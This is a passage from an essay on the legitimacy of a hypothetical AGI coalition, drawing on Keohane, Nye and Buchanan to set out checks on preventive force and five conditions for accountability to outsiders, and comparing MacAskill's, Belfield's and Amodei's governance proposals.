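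Keohane and Nye doubt that worldwide elections could make such clubs accountable, because people accept defeat in a vote only when they feel part of the same community as the winners. They point to other ways of holding officials to account. American voters cannot remove a Supreme Court judge or a Federal Reserve governor, but both institutions publish their reasoning, sometimes after a delay, and lawyers and economists criticise it. An AGI coalition could also publish its reasoning for outsiders to criticise, even if they had no vote.

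### A coalition that asks before it strikes

An AGI coalition might one day want to stop another country from training a dangerous model, by sabotage or force if necessary. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and Keohane addressed a similar problem in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They argued that a state may attack to head off a threat that is not yet imminent only if it accepts checks before and after the attack.

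The state would first take its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body examine the results. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could make its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own checks before and after an attack. Afterwards, the state would face sanctions if its claims had been false or its force excessive, as would states that had wrongly opposed a justified attack. Since a powerful country might refuse to pay compensation, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it hand over the money beforehand, as in the deal that ended the American hostage crisis in Iran in 1981.

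Suppose an AGI coalition thinks a data centre in Brazil is training a model that could help terrorists design a virus, and it wants to disable the centre remotely. Under rules like these, Brazil would see the evidence and could respond to it. The coalition would deposit, say, $10 billion with a neutral bank. After the shutdown, inspectors whom neither side controlled would examine the chips and the logs. If they found that the model was harmless, for example that it was built to forecast the weather, Brazil would get the money.

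This is far better than letting the coalition judge its own actions, but it has limits. A reply, *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), disputes Buchanan and Keohane's case for preventive force. Good procedure can't settle everything, because Brazilians who had done nothing wrong could object to an attack however carefully nine other governments had debated it. The coalition might also have only hours to act, which would leave no time for a hearing beforehand.

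Buchanan and Keohane later came to doubt the democratic coalition. They worried that democratic leaders, who answer to their own voters, may undercount the costs to foreigners, and that excluded powers would see the coalition as a hostile alliance. They preferred agreements in which a fragile democracy decides in advance which states may intervene if someone violently overthrows its government. Brazil could likewise authorise inspectors to shut down a data centre under agreed conditions, and their authority would then come from Brazil.

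Powerful states have a financial reason to accept checks. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion, which the Council had not approved. But a country with AGI may no longer need other countries' money, so it would have to accept the checks before it has AGI.

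### Five conditions, and how the proposals do

These debates suggest what a coalition would have to do before outsiders had reason to see it as more than a bigger group of rulers:

- Any country that meets published standards can join, at a price it can afford.
- Members give outsiders reasons for decisions that endanger them or cut them off, even if secrecy delays publication.
- A body that the members do not control reviews those decisions and can make a breach costly.
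- Outsiders receive definite benefits as a right, which members cannot withdraw at will.
- The coalition's powers end on a fixed date, and outsiders take part in deciding what replaces them.

| Condition | MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" | Belfield's allied partnership | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accession | Partly: every country may buy shares, but members can refuse one | No: the United States and chosen allies | Partly: membership should grow, but nobody has a right to join |
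| Reasons owed | No | Partly: it could share edited safety assessments with adversaries | No |
| Outside review | No | Partly: an international agency could oversee it | No: testing would serve member governments |
| Guaranteed benefits | Largely: shares and access to models, but members decide who qualifies | No: Belfield leaves this to further research | No: members could help developing countries but need not |
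| Expiry date | Largely: new terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, with no rule if talks fail | No | No |

MacAskill's plan does best, mostly because it is the only one with a draft treaty. Other countries can join, but a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. If the project cost $1 trillion (an invented figure), Kenya would have to pay over $10 billion, about 7% of its annual GDP, while Germany could get a seat for about 0.2% of its own. Pricing shares according to national income would fix this at little cost to the other members, because Kenya's income is so small.

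Belfield gives the fullest account of outside review. He imagines an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could monitor the partnership and the transfer of its models, much as the existing agency tracks uranium. He also considers the moral argument that everyone should share the gains from AI because everyone shares the risks, but he notes that many treaties look more like deals. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, poor countries can get benefits in exchange for their genetic resources. People everywhere might have something similar to offer in the text they have put online, which companies use to train their models. Belfield does not know how much bargaining power this text would bring, and it may be very little, because the companies already have it.

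Outside review is the most important condition, because without it members would judge for themselves whether they had met the other four conditions. In MacAskill's plan, for example, the members vote on whether a country is in good standing. They could cut off a country that had done nothing wrong, and that country would have nobody to appeal to. An independent panel could decide a country's standing instead, with little risk to the project's secrets.

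The treaty needs to say what happens if MacAskill's talks fail before the expiry date, because otherwise the United States could carry on with 52% of the votes. The treaty could cut the American share to 40% on that date, the limit that Intelsat eventually set, and give a body chosen by outsiders a piece of the key that unlocks each model. The project could not then run a new model without that piece. Whether this would work depends on the engineering and on nobody having kept a spare copy.

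Even if the coalition met all five conditions, a Kenyan would have no vote in it before her country joined. She would have something closer to what Miller thinks outsiders can demand, and a place to complain if she didn't get it. That might be enough in scenario A, where her government could also seek alternatives, but it would not be enough in scenario C unless the review body held something the coalition needed.

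Forethought's worry about global democracy also applies here, though less strongly, because each condition the allies set gives the United States another reason to build AGI without them. But a duty to explain its decisions would constrain the United States much less than giving outsiders a vote, and the allies could ask for it before they join, while the United States still needs their chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government, for example, could refuse to sign until the treaty included outside review, but Dutch voters would have to care enough about people outside the project, such as Kenyans, to risk a worse deal for themselves.
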